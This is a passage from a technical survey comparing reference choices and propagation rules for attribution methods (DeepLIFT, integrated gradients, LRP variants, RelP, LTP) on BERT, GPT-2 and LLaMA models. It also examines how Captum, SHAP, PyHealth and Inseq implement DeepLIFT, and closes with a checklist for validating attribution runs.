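Enguehard's method, sequential integrated gradients, did best in most of the comparisons. It replaces one word at a time with [MASK] and leaves the others in place. Enguehard reports that it works about equally well with [PAD]. That is true on SST-2, where BERT's comprehensiveness was 0.392 with [MASK] and 0.393 with [PAD], but RoBERTa's comprehensiveness on IMDB was 0.404 with [MASK] and only 0.291 with [PAD].

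Before normalization, each word's score in this method equals the full output minus the output with that word masked. Apart from numerical error, the method therefore ranks words the same way as masking them one by one. DeepLIFT would give the same ranking with these references because only one token changes at a time. The scores no longer add up to a single output difference, and on SST-2 with BERT the average gap was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for standard integrated gradients.

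Bartička also used integrated gradients, comparing other reference inputs on BERT models of four sizes. Bartička tested whether the word with the highest score was the one human annotators had rated as expressing the sentence's sentiment most strongly. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Reference | BERT-base | BERT-medium | BERT-small | BERT-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | 0.293 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.416 |
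| [PAD] | 0.255 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.407 |
| Mean embedding | 0.186 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.365 |
| Artificial input with a neutral output | 0.104 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.292 |
| Random scores | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.065 |

The artificial input did worst on every model, even though its predicted probability was close to 0.5, so a neutral output is not enough to make a good reference. The differences between the zero and [PAD] references are smaller, and for BERT-base the [PAD] result varied by 0.056 between training runs. When Bartička tested three models on Czech news articles, [PAD] did best on two and the zero reference did best on the third.

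Bartička also compared [PAD], [MASK] and [UNK] using KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing random sets of tokens. No token was consistently best on the English reviews. For BERT-base, [PAD] most often identified the top word, but [UNK] overlapped most with the top five. On the Czech articles, [UNK] did worst for all three models. These tests measure agreement with human annotations or keywords, so a faithful explanation of a model that relies on unexpected words could still score poorly.

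*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tested zero, mean, [PAD] and [MASK] references by removing words instead of consulting annotators. It measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which gave different rankings. On one metric, zero, mean and [PAD] were about equally good and [MASK] was worse. On the other, [MASK] was best, followed closely by zero, and mean and [PAD] were worst. The paper recommends zero because it did well on both, which conflicts with a general preference for [MASK]. Enguehard didn't test zero embeddings as a separate reference, so his results show only that [MASK] beat [PAD].

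## Adaptations that replace or fix the reference activations

Several methods keep a backward pass like DeepLIFT's but replace each reference activation with zero or the activation's actual value, so they never run a reference input. This avoids the search for a neutral text but changes what the scores explain. Other methods run a contrasting prompt but use it for only part of the calculation.

### Two product rules as special cases

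For a product $ab$, the symmetric product rule credits $a$ with $\tfrac12(b + b^0)\,\Delta a$ and $b$ with $\tfrac12(a + a^0)\,\Delta b$.

If both reference activations are zero, then $\Delta a = a$ and $\Delta b = b$, so each factor gets $\tfrac12 ab$. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024), a version of LRP developed for transformers, uses this equal split as its product rule.

Let $a$ be an attention weight and $b$ the value vector it multiplies. If the reference activation is the actual activation for $a$ and zero for $b$, then $\Delta a = 0$, so the weight receives no attribution and the value receives $\tfrac12(a + a)\,b = ab$. This is the frozen-attention rule in *XAI for Transformers*.

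In the earlier example, the attention weights were (0.9, 0.1), the values were (4, 1), and the output was 3.7. The three choices of reference activations divide the credit as follows.

| Reference activations | First weight | Second weight | First value | Second value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a reference run: weights 0.5, values 1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Zero for weights and values (equal split) | 1.8 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
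| Actual weights, zero values (frozen attention) | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The attributions in the last two rows add up to the whole output of 3.7, because an output computed from zero values is zero. DeepLIFT's attributions add up to only 2.7, the amount by which the output exceeds the reference output.

There may be no real input that produces these reference activations. Attention weights can't all be zero, and frozen attention combines the weights from the actual text with values of zero, even though the model computes both from the same vectors.

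Fixed reference activations can also be inconsistent between operations. In DeepLIFT, the reference output of each operation is the reference input of the next, so summation-to-delta holds across layers. Suppose instead that a linear layer computes $y = 2x + 1$ with $x = 3$, and that every reference activation is zero. The next layer assigns $y$ its full value of 7, but $x$ accounts for only 6 of it. The remaining 1 comes from the bias, and no token receives it. This is why LRP scores add up exactly to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes.

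Most of the other rules in these methods are also DeepLIFT rules with particular reference activations.

| Operation | Rule | Equivalent reference activations |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | Multiplier $\Phi(x)$ | Zero input, by the Rescale rule |
| Layer normalization | Treat the standard deviation as a constant | Zero for the centred vector, actual value for the inverse root |
| Attention weights times values, LRP | All credit to the values | Actual weights, zero values |
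| Attention weights times values, AttnLRP | Half each | Zero for both |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | Ordinary gradient times the score | None: it uses a slope at one point |

### LRP with frozen attention

*XAI for Transformers* explains why gradient times input fails to preserve the total in attention and layer normalization. In attention, the method counts the same output several times. For one query, multiplying each value by its gradient already gives the whole output, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. The keys then add

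$$\sum_j s_j\, \frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \sum_j a_j s_j (v_j - o),$$

which is the covariance between the scores and the values under the attention weights. The query adds the same amount again, so without biases the total is $o$ plus twice this covariance. With scores of 2 and 0.1 and values of 4 and 1, the output is 3.61, but the contributions sum to 4.90.

Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. The contributions entering it sum to only

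$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + v}$$

times the contributions leaving it, where $v$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ is the small stabilizing constant. With a variance of 1, this fraction is about one in 100,000 for GPT-2 and one in a trillion for BERT. Doubling a centred vector leaves its normalized version almost unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the vector is nearly zero. BERT normalizes the sum of each token's embeddings before the first block. Gradient times input, applied to that sum, therefore gives every token a score of almost zero.

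Both problems disappear if the attention weights and the standard deviations are constants. The method then takes four steps:

1. Run the model once on the actual text.
2. Mark every attention weight and every standard deviation as a constant, which takes one call to PyTorch's `detach()` function in each attention head and normalization layer.
3. Compute the ordinary gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings.
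4. Multiply each embedding by its gradient and sum over its coordinates.

Queries and keys get no credit, because they affect the output only through the attention weights, which are treated as constants. The original version used the ordinary gradient for the feed-forward layer's activation function. Later versions also treat the factor $\Phi(x)$ in that function as a constant.

*XAI for Transformers* tested each change separately. It started with a text made entirely of [UNK] tokens, restored the original tokens in order of their scores, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table shows the area under this curve for two sets of film reviews and two sets of tweets (higher is better).

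| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotion in tweets | Hate in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Frozen attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Constant standard deviation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement on all four text datasets came from the layer normalization rule. On IMDB, freezing the attention weights alone made the result slightly worse. On the other three, it added between 0.003 and 0.017, while the normalization rule alone added between 0.041 and 0.064. These results support treating the standard deviation as constant more strongly than they support withholding credit from queries and keys.

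### AttnLRP and the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that frozen attention avoids the softmax instead of explaining it. AttnLRP gives half of each product to the attention weights, so it needs a rule to pass that credit back to the scores. It uses the slope of the softmax at the actual scores. If $m_{a_j}$ is the multiplier arriving at weight $a_j$, each score receives

$$C_{s_j} = s_j\, a_j \Big( m_{a_j} - \sum_l a_l\, m_{a_l} \Big).$$

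The equal split then divides this between the query and the key.

The softmax rule doesn't preserve the total credit, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. With $N$ scores of zero, softmax still gives each token a weight of $1/N$, much as a linear layer with a bias has a nonzero output when its input is zero. They therefore assign part of the credit to an implicit bias. They also report that most rules that force the total to stay the same can become numerically unstable.

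In the softmax example, A and B have scores of 2 and 0.1, and A's weight is 0.870. The rule gives +0.226 to A's score and −0.011 to B's, a total of 0.215, which leaves 0.655 of the weight uncredited. Of this, 0.5 is the weight A would have if both scores were zero. The other 0.155 is an error from using the slope at one point for a curved function.

This error grows when attention is concentrated on one token, because softmax is nearly flat there. In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 5, AttnLRP's rule gives the two scores +0.066 and −0.033, compared with Shapley values of +0.743 and −0.250. AttnLRP therefore credits queries and keys in principle but may give them very little in such cases, a failure DeepLIFT was designed to avoid.

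AttnLRP's original software replaces PyTorch's backward function for every layer. AttnLRP is equivalent to a modified gradient times input, so a simpler program can compute it. This program splits each product in half and marks one half as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the output. In *A Close Look*, the simpler program ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original on BERT-base.

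### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit also freezes the attention weights and standard deviations, but it replaces the backward pass with a second forward computation. The final vector in GPT-2 is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward layers. The next-token logit is a dot product with this vector, so ALTI-Logit can split the logit into one term per layer.

ALTI-Logit leaves each feed-forward layer's term as it is and divides each attention layer's term among the positions that supplied the values. Above the first layer, the vectors at those positions already mix information from several tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates how much each position contributed to each other position in every layer. It then multiplies these estimates across layers to trace the credit back to the original tokens.

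ALTI-Logit's token scores don't add up to the full logit. If feed-forward layers contribute 1.5 to a logit of 5, the token scores sum to only 3.5, whereas DeepLIFT and LRP would trace the 1.5 back to the tokens too. ALTI-Logit also depends on normalization coming before each layer, as in GPT-2, so it would need a substantial redesign to work with BERT.

### Finding the subject of a verb

*A Close Look*, published in February 2025, compared LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit on subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so an explanation of the model's choice should point to that word. The test used about 29,000 examples from natural text, with the subject identified by a parser. The methods had to explain the difference between the logits for the correct verb form and the form with the opposite number. The analysis included only examples where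 the model chose the correct form.

The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP (frozen attention) | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
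| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was best on BERT-large and both LLaMA models, and ALTI-Logit was best on both GPT-2 models. On BERT-base, AttnLRP tied with plain gradient magnitude, though gradient magnitude scored slightly higher on a measure based on the subject's rank (0.718 against 0.705). On GPT-2, LRP gave the subject a slightly larger share of positive credit than ALTI-Logit did.

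LRP and AttnLRP differ mainly in whether the attention weights receive credit. Giving them credit helped on BERT and LLaMA-3 but hurt on GPT-2, and *A Close Look* does not explain why. So neither choice of reference activations is clearly better for transformers in general.

A fourth measure shows how much such results depend on the scoring. It counted a token as correct if the subject had a positive score and every other token had a zero or negative one. By this measure, no method did much better than random scores, and most did worse. A positive score on another word isn't necessarily a mistake, since other words can also help indicate whether the subject is plural.

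Which word counts as the correct answer matters just as much. An earlier benchmark for ALTI-Logit treated the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, the subject's average reciprocal rank rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 after the correction. Even with the right subject, the test relies on the assumption that the model gets the verb right for the reason a linguist would give. The comparison did not include DeepLIFT.

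### The disagreement with leave-one-out scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with a more direct measure, the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when a single token is removed. Computing these scores takes one forward pass per token, so a single backward pass that gave similar scores would be useful.

Their first criticism is that the equal split makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Take $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24 in either case. DeepLIFT's symmetric product rule has the same weakness, and it gives exactly these scores when the reference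 activations are zero.

To measure the effect, You and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits using attention without softmax, where the program can multiply either queries and keys or keys and values first. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37. The program can't regroup the products this way in ordinary attention because there is a softmax between them.

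The second criticism concerns the softmax rule. For this criticism, You and colleagues used BERT-base, fine-tuned on film reviews, and removed tokens with the attention mask. They also removed many tokens one after another, starting with either the least or the most relevant. The "separation" in the table is the difference between the scores for these two orders, and higher is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Separation, SST | Separation, IMDB |
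|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP (frozen attention) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, freezing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers, which suggests that AttnLRP's softmax rule lowers the correlation most there. But on IMDB, the two methods had almost equal correlations.

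The separation scores weaken the case for treating leave-one-out as the standard, because on IMDB it scored less than half as high as either version of LRP. A long review may contain several words of praise, and removing one may change little because the others remain. The two interchangeable inputs in the small ReLU network showed the same effect. A low correlation with leave-one-out can therefore mean either that a method is wrong or that it correctly assigns importance to redundant words.

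The grammar test also complicates the conclusion, because AttnLRP found the subject more often than LRP did on both BERT models. This may be because queries and keys matter more for finding a subject than for detecting sentiment, where much of the evidence is in the words themselves, but neither experiment tested this. You et al. limit their claims to BERT and small networks and do not propose a better rule.

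### References from a contrasting prompt

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measures the change in the output. This gives the effect of that component directly, but it requires a separate forward pass for each one. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activation $n$ and an output measure $L$, the estimate is

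$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{original}} .$$

The first factor is DeepLIFT's difference from reference with the sign reversed, where the contrasting prompt is the reference input. The second factor is an ordinary gradient, whereas DeepLIFT would use a multiplier computed from both runs. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

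For a single product, the gradient predicts the effect of a patch better than DeepLIFT does. In the example with weights of (0.9, 0.1), attribution patching predicts exactly how far the output falls when the first value or both weights return to their references. DeepLIFT's contributions are smaller than these drops because it splits the joint term.

The gradient gives a poor estimate of a patch's effect when a nonlinearity is flat at the original activation. Suppose the attention scores are 10 and 5, and patching a key would reduce the first score to 0. The first attention weight would fall by 0.987, from 0.993 to 0.007, but the gradient-based estimate is only 0.066. AtP*, a variant of attribution patching, corrects this for queries and keys. It recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to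 those weights. Like the Rescale rule, this correction uses a finite change, but it treats the softmax as a whole.

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activations between the two prompts but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It computes this coefficient on the original prompt alone, with frozen attention, a constant standard deviation and $\Phi(x)$ as the multiplier for a GELU. The reference activations are therefore inconsistent, because the method takes them from a real prompt to measure a component's change but from LRP's fixed values to compute the effect of that change.

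In the earlier GELU example, the input is 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the contrasting one. The output differs by 2.11, while the gradient estimate is 3.26 and the RelP estimate is 2.93. RelP is closer here, but its scores needn't add up to the output difference.

The test used the indirect object identification task. In "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", the model should continue with "John". The contrasting prompt swaps the two names' roles. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 such pairs from templates and measured how well each method's scores correlated with those from activation patching. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the other models tested, including two smaller versions of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2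 families.

Such a large gain suggests that the choice of multiplier matters a lot, even when the reference prompt stays the same, but the prompts for this comparison came from only three sentence templates. Because RelP freezes attention, it gives a score of zero to any feed-forward layer that affects the answer only by changing where later layers attend. The experiments compared RelP with attribution patching and integrated gradients, so they don't show whether DeepLIFT's own multipliers, which use both prompts throughout, would do as well.

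### Adjustable shares for queries, keys and values

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) returns to using a single prompt with no reference run. Its method, LTP, starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and propagates it backward through the layers. A component's score is the dot product of its activation and the vector propagated back to it.

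LTP lets the user choose how to divide the credit in each attention layer among queries, keys and values, as long as the shares sum to one. By default, the value path gets 1/2 and the query and key paths get 1/4 each. The symmetric product rule gives the same shares when the reference activations are zero. LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so its scores don't add up to the logit either.

On a dataset of factual statements, the best way to split the credit depended on whether the scores were for input tokens or model components. Token scores were most faithful when the content paths, such as the values, received 50% to 70% of the credit. For attention heads and individual neurons, the best share for those paths was about 20%, with the rest going to queries, keys and gates. This difference may not hold more widely.

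To compare methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. They measured how much of the correct token's probability remained when only the top-scoring tokens were kept, and subtracted how much remained when those tokens were removed. LTP scored highest on all three datasets. Its lead was small on reading comprehension (74.8 against 72.4 for average attention weights) but large on film reviews (30.2 against 11.9 for the next best method). The comparison included no version of LRP, so it doesn't show whether adjustable shares improve on AttnLRP. The model also never saw zero embeddings in training.

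A check against activation patching avoids that last problem. Across all 1,024 attention heads in the same model, LTP's scores on indirect object identification correlated at 0.80 with the effects measured by patching, and the two methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.39, which Jantsch and colleagues attribute to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect. LTP was also much faster on long texts, taking 129 seconds on the reading comprehension data, compared with about 5,370 for activation patching.

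### LRP for any sequence of operations

The methods so far need special code for each kind of layer, and new architectures keep introducing new kinds. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines LRP rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its software, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients. Its rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models, including every step in GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large.

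Addition is one of the harder cases. PyTorch doesn't store the two numbers being added, because the gradient doesn't depend on them, but LRP needs them to divide the credit. DynamicLRP therefore waits to divide the credit until it has recovered the numbers from elsewhere in the record. DeepLIFT wouldn't need this step, since its multiplier for each term of a sum is always one.

Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the credit for a sum in proportion to the absolute sizes of its terms. In the sum 3 + (−1) = 2, the terms receive 1.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT with zero reference activations instead gives them 3 and −1, which shows that the second term lowered the result. The difference matters in a transformer because every residual connection is an addition, and a layer's output often partly cancels the vector it is added to.

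DynamicLRP's main test on text used question answering. In 97.5% of 5,844 examples, the highest-scoring token for RoBERTa-large lay inside the answer the model had marked. For Flan-T5-large, where the software used AttnLRP's rules, the figure was 98.6%. The test included no competing method and may be easy. RoBERTa uses each token's final vector to decide whether the answer starts there, and residual connections link that vector directly to the token's embedding. Even a crude method could therefore give the answer's tokens high scores while missing the question words that led the model to choose them.

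## What DeepLIFT software computes on BERT and GPT

"DeepLIFT on BERT" has referred to several different calculations. The 2017 rules don't cover attention products, softmax or layer normalization, so each program has to handle them another way, often by using the ordinary gradient. Two DeepLIFT programs can therefore produce different scores for the same model, text and reference.

### The 2019 study of BERT

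In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a seminar paper from Saarland University, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta applied DeepLIFT to BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer. PyTorch couldn't attach backward hooks (functions that alter a gradient as it passes through a module) to modules as complex as BERT's, so they wrote their own backward pass. They also changed DeepLIFT's propagation algorithm to save memory.

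The paper gives no formulas for these changes, so a reader can't tell how the program divided credit in the attention products, the softmax or layer normalization. It doesn't name the reference input either.

The results are heat maps of token scores, one for each layer. For the question "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", the early layers highlighted the separator tokens, then punctuation, then words. The word "beyonce" stood out until layer 4, faded from layer 5, and returned in the last layers. The output highlighted only the answer, "late 1990s". Arkhangelskaia and Dutta interpret this as BERT searching for the answer and then checking it against the question.

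They ran no faithfulness test, and the last heat map is weak evidence for their interpretation. BERT scores each token as a possible start of the answer using only that token's final vector, and it scores possible ends the same way. If the targets were logits, only the token being scored could have received credit at the output, however BERT found the answer.

### Captum's older design

The Kundaje lab's DeepLIFT repository has had no new code since April 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Public facing deeplift repo*. For BERT and GPT, general libraries such as Captum matter more.

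In PyTorch, a model can call softmax or GELU as a module (an object stored in the model) or as a plain function. Captum's older DeepLIFT code searched the model for activation modules and attached a hook to each. In the backward pass, the hook replaced the activation's slope with the Rescale multiplier. All other operations kept their ordinary gradients.

This works for linear layers, because their ordinary gradient is the Linear rule. But it left matrix products, softmax functions and layer normalization without a DeepLIFT rule. In the earlier example of attention weights and values, the contributions would add up to 3.9 instead of 2.7.

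In a typical classifier built on Hugging Face's standard BERT, the only activation that older versions of Captum could adjust was the tanh just before the classification layer. The hooks missed the GELU, which isn't PyTorch's GELU module, and the softmax, which isn't a stored module. The resulting scores were close to the gradient at the actual text multiplied by the embeddings' difference from the reference. This comes from reading the code, not from measurement, but it means that some published "DeepLIFT" scores for BERT may barely use DeepLIFT's rules.

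The 2020 bug report on Lightrun, in which a user made BERT's softmax visible to Captum, includes a later measurement on a BERT model for film reviews. Changing how the softmax rule normalized its result took the convergence delta from 1,294,020 to −8.53. The remaining gap of 8.53 could still be larger than the whole output difference, because the logits of such a classifier usually span only a few units.

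### When the rules changed

Captum probably added DeepLIFT rules for operations called as functions in version 0.9.0 or soon after. The source code on its website in June 2026 has these rules, but the release notes for versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.0, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, don't mention them. piwheels' *captum* page dates version 0.8.0 to 27 March 2025 and version 0.9.0 to 17 April 2026.

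The documentation doesn't help much in telling the versions apart. The PyPI description of version 0.9.0, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, still says only that DeepLIFT supports the Rescale rule and doesn't support every nonlinear activation. Searching the installed file `deep_lift.py` for `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`, the class that applies the new rules, is more reliable.

### What the June 2026 version covers

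Captum now intercepts certain PyTorch functions while the model runs and gives them a DeepLIFT backward pass. All other functions keep their ordinary gradients.

| Operation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Linear maps and residual additions | Ordinary gradient, which is the Linear rule |
| Products of two changing matrices, through `matmul`, `mm` or `bmm` | Symmetric product rule |
| The same products through `einsum` | Ordinary gradient |
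| Element-wise multiplication or division of two changing quantities | Average over the two orders of change |
| Softmax function | Subtraction of the maximum, then exponential, sum and division |
| GELU function, squares, inverse square root | Rescale |
| Other powers, ordinary square root | Ordinary gradient |
| Layer normalization as a single function | Ordinary gradient |
| Fused attention | Ordinary gradient |
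| SiLU | Ordinary gradient |

How a programmer writes a formula therefore affects the scores. GPT-2 uses an approximation of the GELU:

$$\tfrac12 x\left(1 + \tanh\!\big[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715\,x^3)\big]\right).$$

If the model calls PyTorch's GELU function with the tanh option, Captum applies Rescale to the whole formula. If the model's code computes the formula step by step, as Hugging Face's GPT-2 does, Captum has rules for the tanh and the product but not for the cube. In the second case, when $x$ goes from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2.113, but the contributions add up to 2.259, 7% too much.

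Captum uses an ordinary gradient for the SiLU activation in newer models when it is implemented as a single function. This overstates SiLU's contribution by 24% when its input goes from 0 to 2. Writing SiLU as $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$ satisfies summation-to-delta, because Captum has rules for both the sigmoid and the multiplication.

Captum runs the actual text and the reference together in one batch, with the actual text in the first half. It applies a rule only if the tensor takes part in the gradient calculation and its first dimension has an even size. It doesn't check that this dimension is the batch, and some transformer code puts the token position first. With 128 tokens, Captum would then compare position 1 with position 65 instead of comparing the text with the reference. With 127 tokens, it would use ordinary gradients. Hugging Face's BERT and GPT-2 put the batch first, so they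 avoid this error.

GPT's causal mask can cause a more visible failure. If the code adds minus infinity to the scores of later positions, Captum subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity to find the difference from reference. The undefined result spreads to the queries and keys in the backward pass. Using a very large negative number instead of minus infinity avoids the problem because the difference is then zero.

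### Layer normalization

BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 each have 25 layer normalizations. PyTorch normally computes each one as a single function, which Captum doesn't intercept.

This makes a large difference in the earlier example, where a vector changed from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (7, −1, 1, 1). The five-step rule of Kakati and Puhan accounts for the whole rise of 0.667 in the first output coordinate. The ordinary gradient at the actual vector gives the first input coordinate +0.111 and the fourth −0.074, which total only 0.037. The gradient misses most of the change because normalization cancels most of the effect of a small further increase in the first coordinate, which is already large.

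A user can fix this by replacing each layer normalization with a version that uses separate basic operations to subtract the mean, square, average, take the inverse square root and multiply. Captum has a suitable rule for each operation, and together these rules amount to the five-step rule. However, if the code takes an ordinary square root and divides by it, Captum has a rule for the division but not for the square root.

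### Fused and unfused attention

Many models now compute attention with PyTorch's `scaled_dot_product_attention`. This function combines both matrix products and the softmax, which makes the model faster, but Captum can't access the separate steps and uses an ordinary gradient for all of attention. In Hugging Face's library, the setting `attn_implementation="eager"` runs the steps separately.

The unfused version is better only in some respects, because Captum's softmax function assigns the credit for the maximum to the wrong scores. Both effects appear when the scores of tokens A and B go from (0, 0) to (2, 0.1) and their values go from (1, 1) to (4, 1), which raises the output by 2.610. The following figures come from applying the rules by hand.

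| Calculation | A's score | B's score | A's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused attention, ordinary gradient | +0.679 | −0.034 | +2.610 | 3.255 |
| Unfused attention, June 2026 Captum | 0 | +0.555 | +2.055 | 2.610 |
| Unfused attention, with the maximum's credit corrected | +0.584 | −0.029 | +2.055 | 2.610 |

Fused attention gives a total that is 25% too high, but it gives the right signs, since A's score raised the output and B's slightly lowered it. Unfused attention gives the exact total but assigns all of A's credit to B's score. A user who chose between them by convergence delta would pick unfused attention, which misidentifies the important score.

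For BERT or GPT-2 with unfused attention and standard layer normalization, the contributions will generally not add up to the output difference. Rewriting the normalization should remove much of the gap. Some would remain where an attention score is the same in both runs, and credit would still be divided incorrectly among the scores. These predictions also come from reading the code, so anyone relying on Captum should test them on their own model.

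### SHAP, PyHealth and Inseq

DeepExplainer is the part of the SHAP library that computes DeepSHAP. A comment in Captum's source credits it with the rule for functions of two changing inputs. For a function $f(a, b)$, the first input receives

$$C_a = \tfrac12\big[f(a,b) - f(a^0,b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(a,b^0) - f(a^0,b^0)\big],$$

and the second input receives the mirror image. For multiplication, this is the symmetric product rule. For division, suppose $a$ goes from 2 to 6 and $b$ from 1 to 2, so that the ratio rises from 2 to 3. Then $a$ gets +3 and $b$ gets −2.

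The two libraries therefore share both this rule and the error with the softmax maximum. But SHAP has separate code for TensorFlow and PyTorch, and its PyTorch code has traditionally relied on module hooks, as older versions of Captum did, so DeepExplainer could give the same BERT model different scores depending on the framework.

PyHealth, a library for models of health records, has a simpler version of DeepLIFT. It applies the Rescale rule to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh modules and uses ordinary gradients for everything else, including GELU, attention and layer normalization. The default reference for medical codes and other tokens is the unknown token. This version works with PyHealth's own model classes, so a user would have to adapt BERT or GPT to fit them.

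PyHealth then multiplies all the contributions by a single factor so that they add up to the output difference. In the earlier attention example, this would shrink the gradient's contributions for the two weights and the first value to 1.11, −0.28 and 1.87, compared with 1.0, −0.4 and 2.1 under the symmetric product rule. The scaled scores have the correct total, but the scaling can't correct how that total is divided among them.

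Scaling can also reverse the signs of contributions. Suppose two tokens get contributions of 2 and −3, but the output rose by 0.5. The scaling factor is then −0.5, which turns the contributions into −1 and +1.5. Because of this step, a convergence delta of zero from PyHealth doesn't show whether its rules suit the model.

PyHealth's code also appears to fail on the ReLU example that motivates DeepLIFT, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with $x$ going from 0 to 2. The code multiplies the incoming gradient by a correction, and PyTorch then applies the ReLU's own derivative. That derivative is zero at the actual input, so the product is zero whatever the correction. The input therefore gets zero attribution even though the output rose by 1. The final scaling doesn't correct this because it skips totals close to zero.

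Inseq is a library for explaining text generation, including by GPT-type models. It calls Captum's `LayerDeepLift` instead of implementing its own DeepLIFT rules. A Captum update can therefore change the scores that the same Inseq command gives, even if Inseq hasn't changed.

### Checking a run

A good first check on a run is its convergence delta. Captum's PyPI description calls the size of the delta an approximation error, which is accurate for integrated gradients, where more steps along the path usually reduce it. DeepLIFT doesn't use steps, so if its delta is too large to be rounding error, some operation in the model has a missing or faulty rule, or the forward passes on the input and the baseline differ in something besides the input.

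The following procedure checks more than the total.

1. **Record the setup.** Note the library version, the attention setting and whether the target is a logit. Switch off dropout, which would otherwise remove different neurons in the two runs. A bug report on GitHub shows why the version matters. Between Captum 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, the gradients passed to the DeepLIFT rules changed format, and the max-pooling rule apparently wasn't updated, so it used only the first part of the gradient.

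2. **Fix the reference explicitly.** Users normally start from the embedding layer with Captum's `LayerDeepLift`. If they don't supply a reference, Captum uses zero for every token index. In BERT's vocabulary, index 0 is [PAD], so the default also replaces [CLS] and [SEP]. In GPT-2's vocabulary, index 0 is an exclamation mark, so the reference is a row of exclamation marks. The attention mask should go in as an additional argument, because Captum then uses the same mask for both runs.

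3. **Compare the convergence delta with the output difference.** A delta of 0.05 is small if the output rose by 2.8 but not if it rose by 0.04. Several texts are better than one, because errors in different parts of the model can cancel by chance.

4. **Repeat the calculation at each block.** The output of a block, taken over all positions, determines everything that follows. The contributions at every block should therefore add up to the same output difference. Starting at the last block and working down shows where the gap appears. It is also a test that Arkhangelskaia and Dutta could have applied to their layer-by-layer scores.

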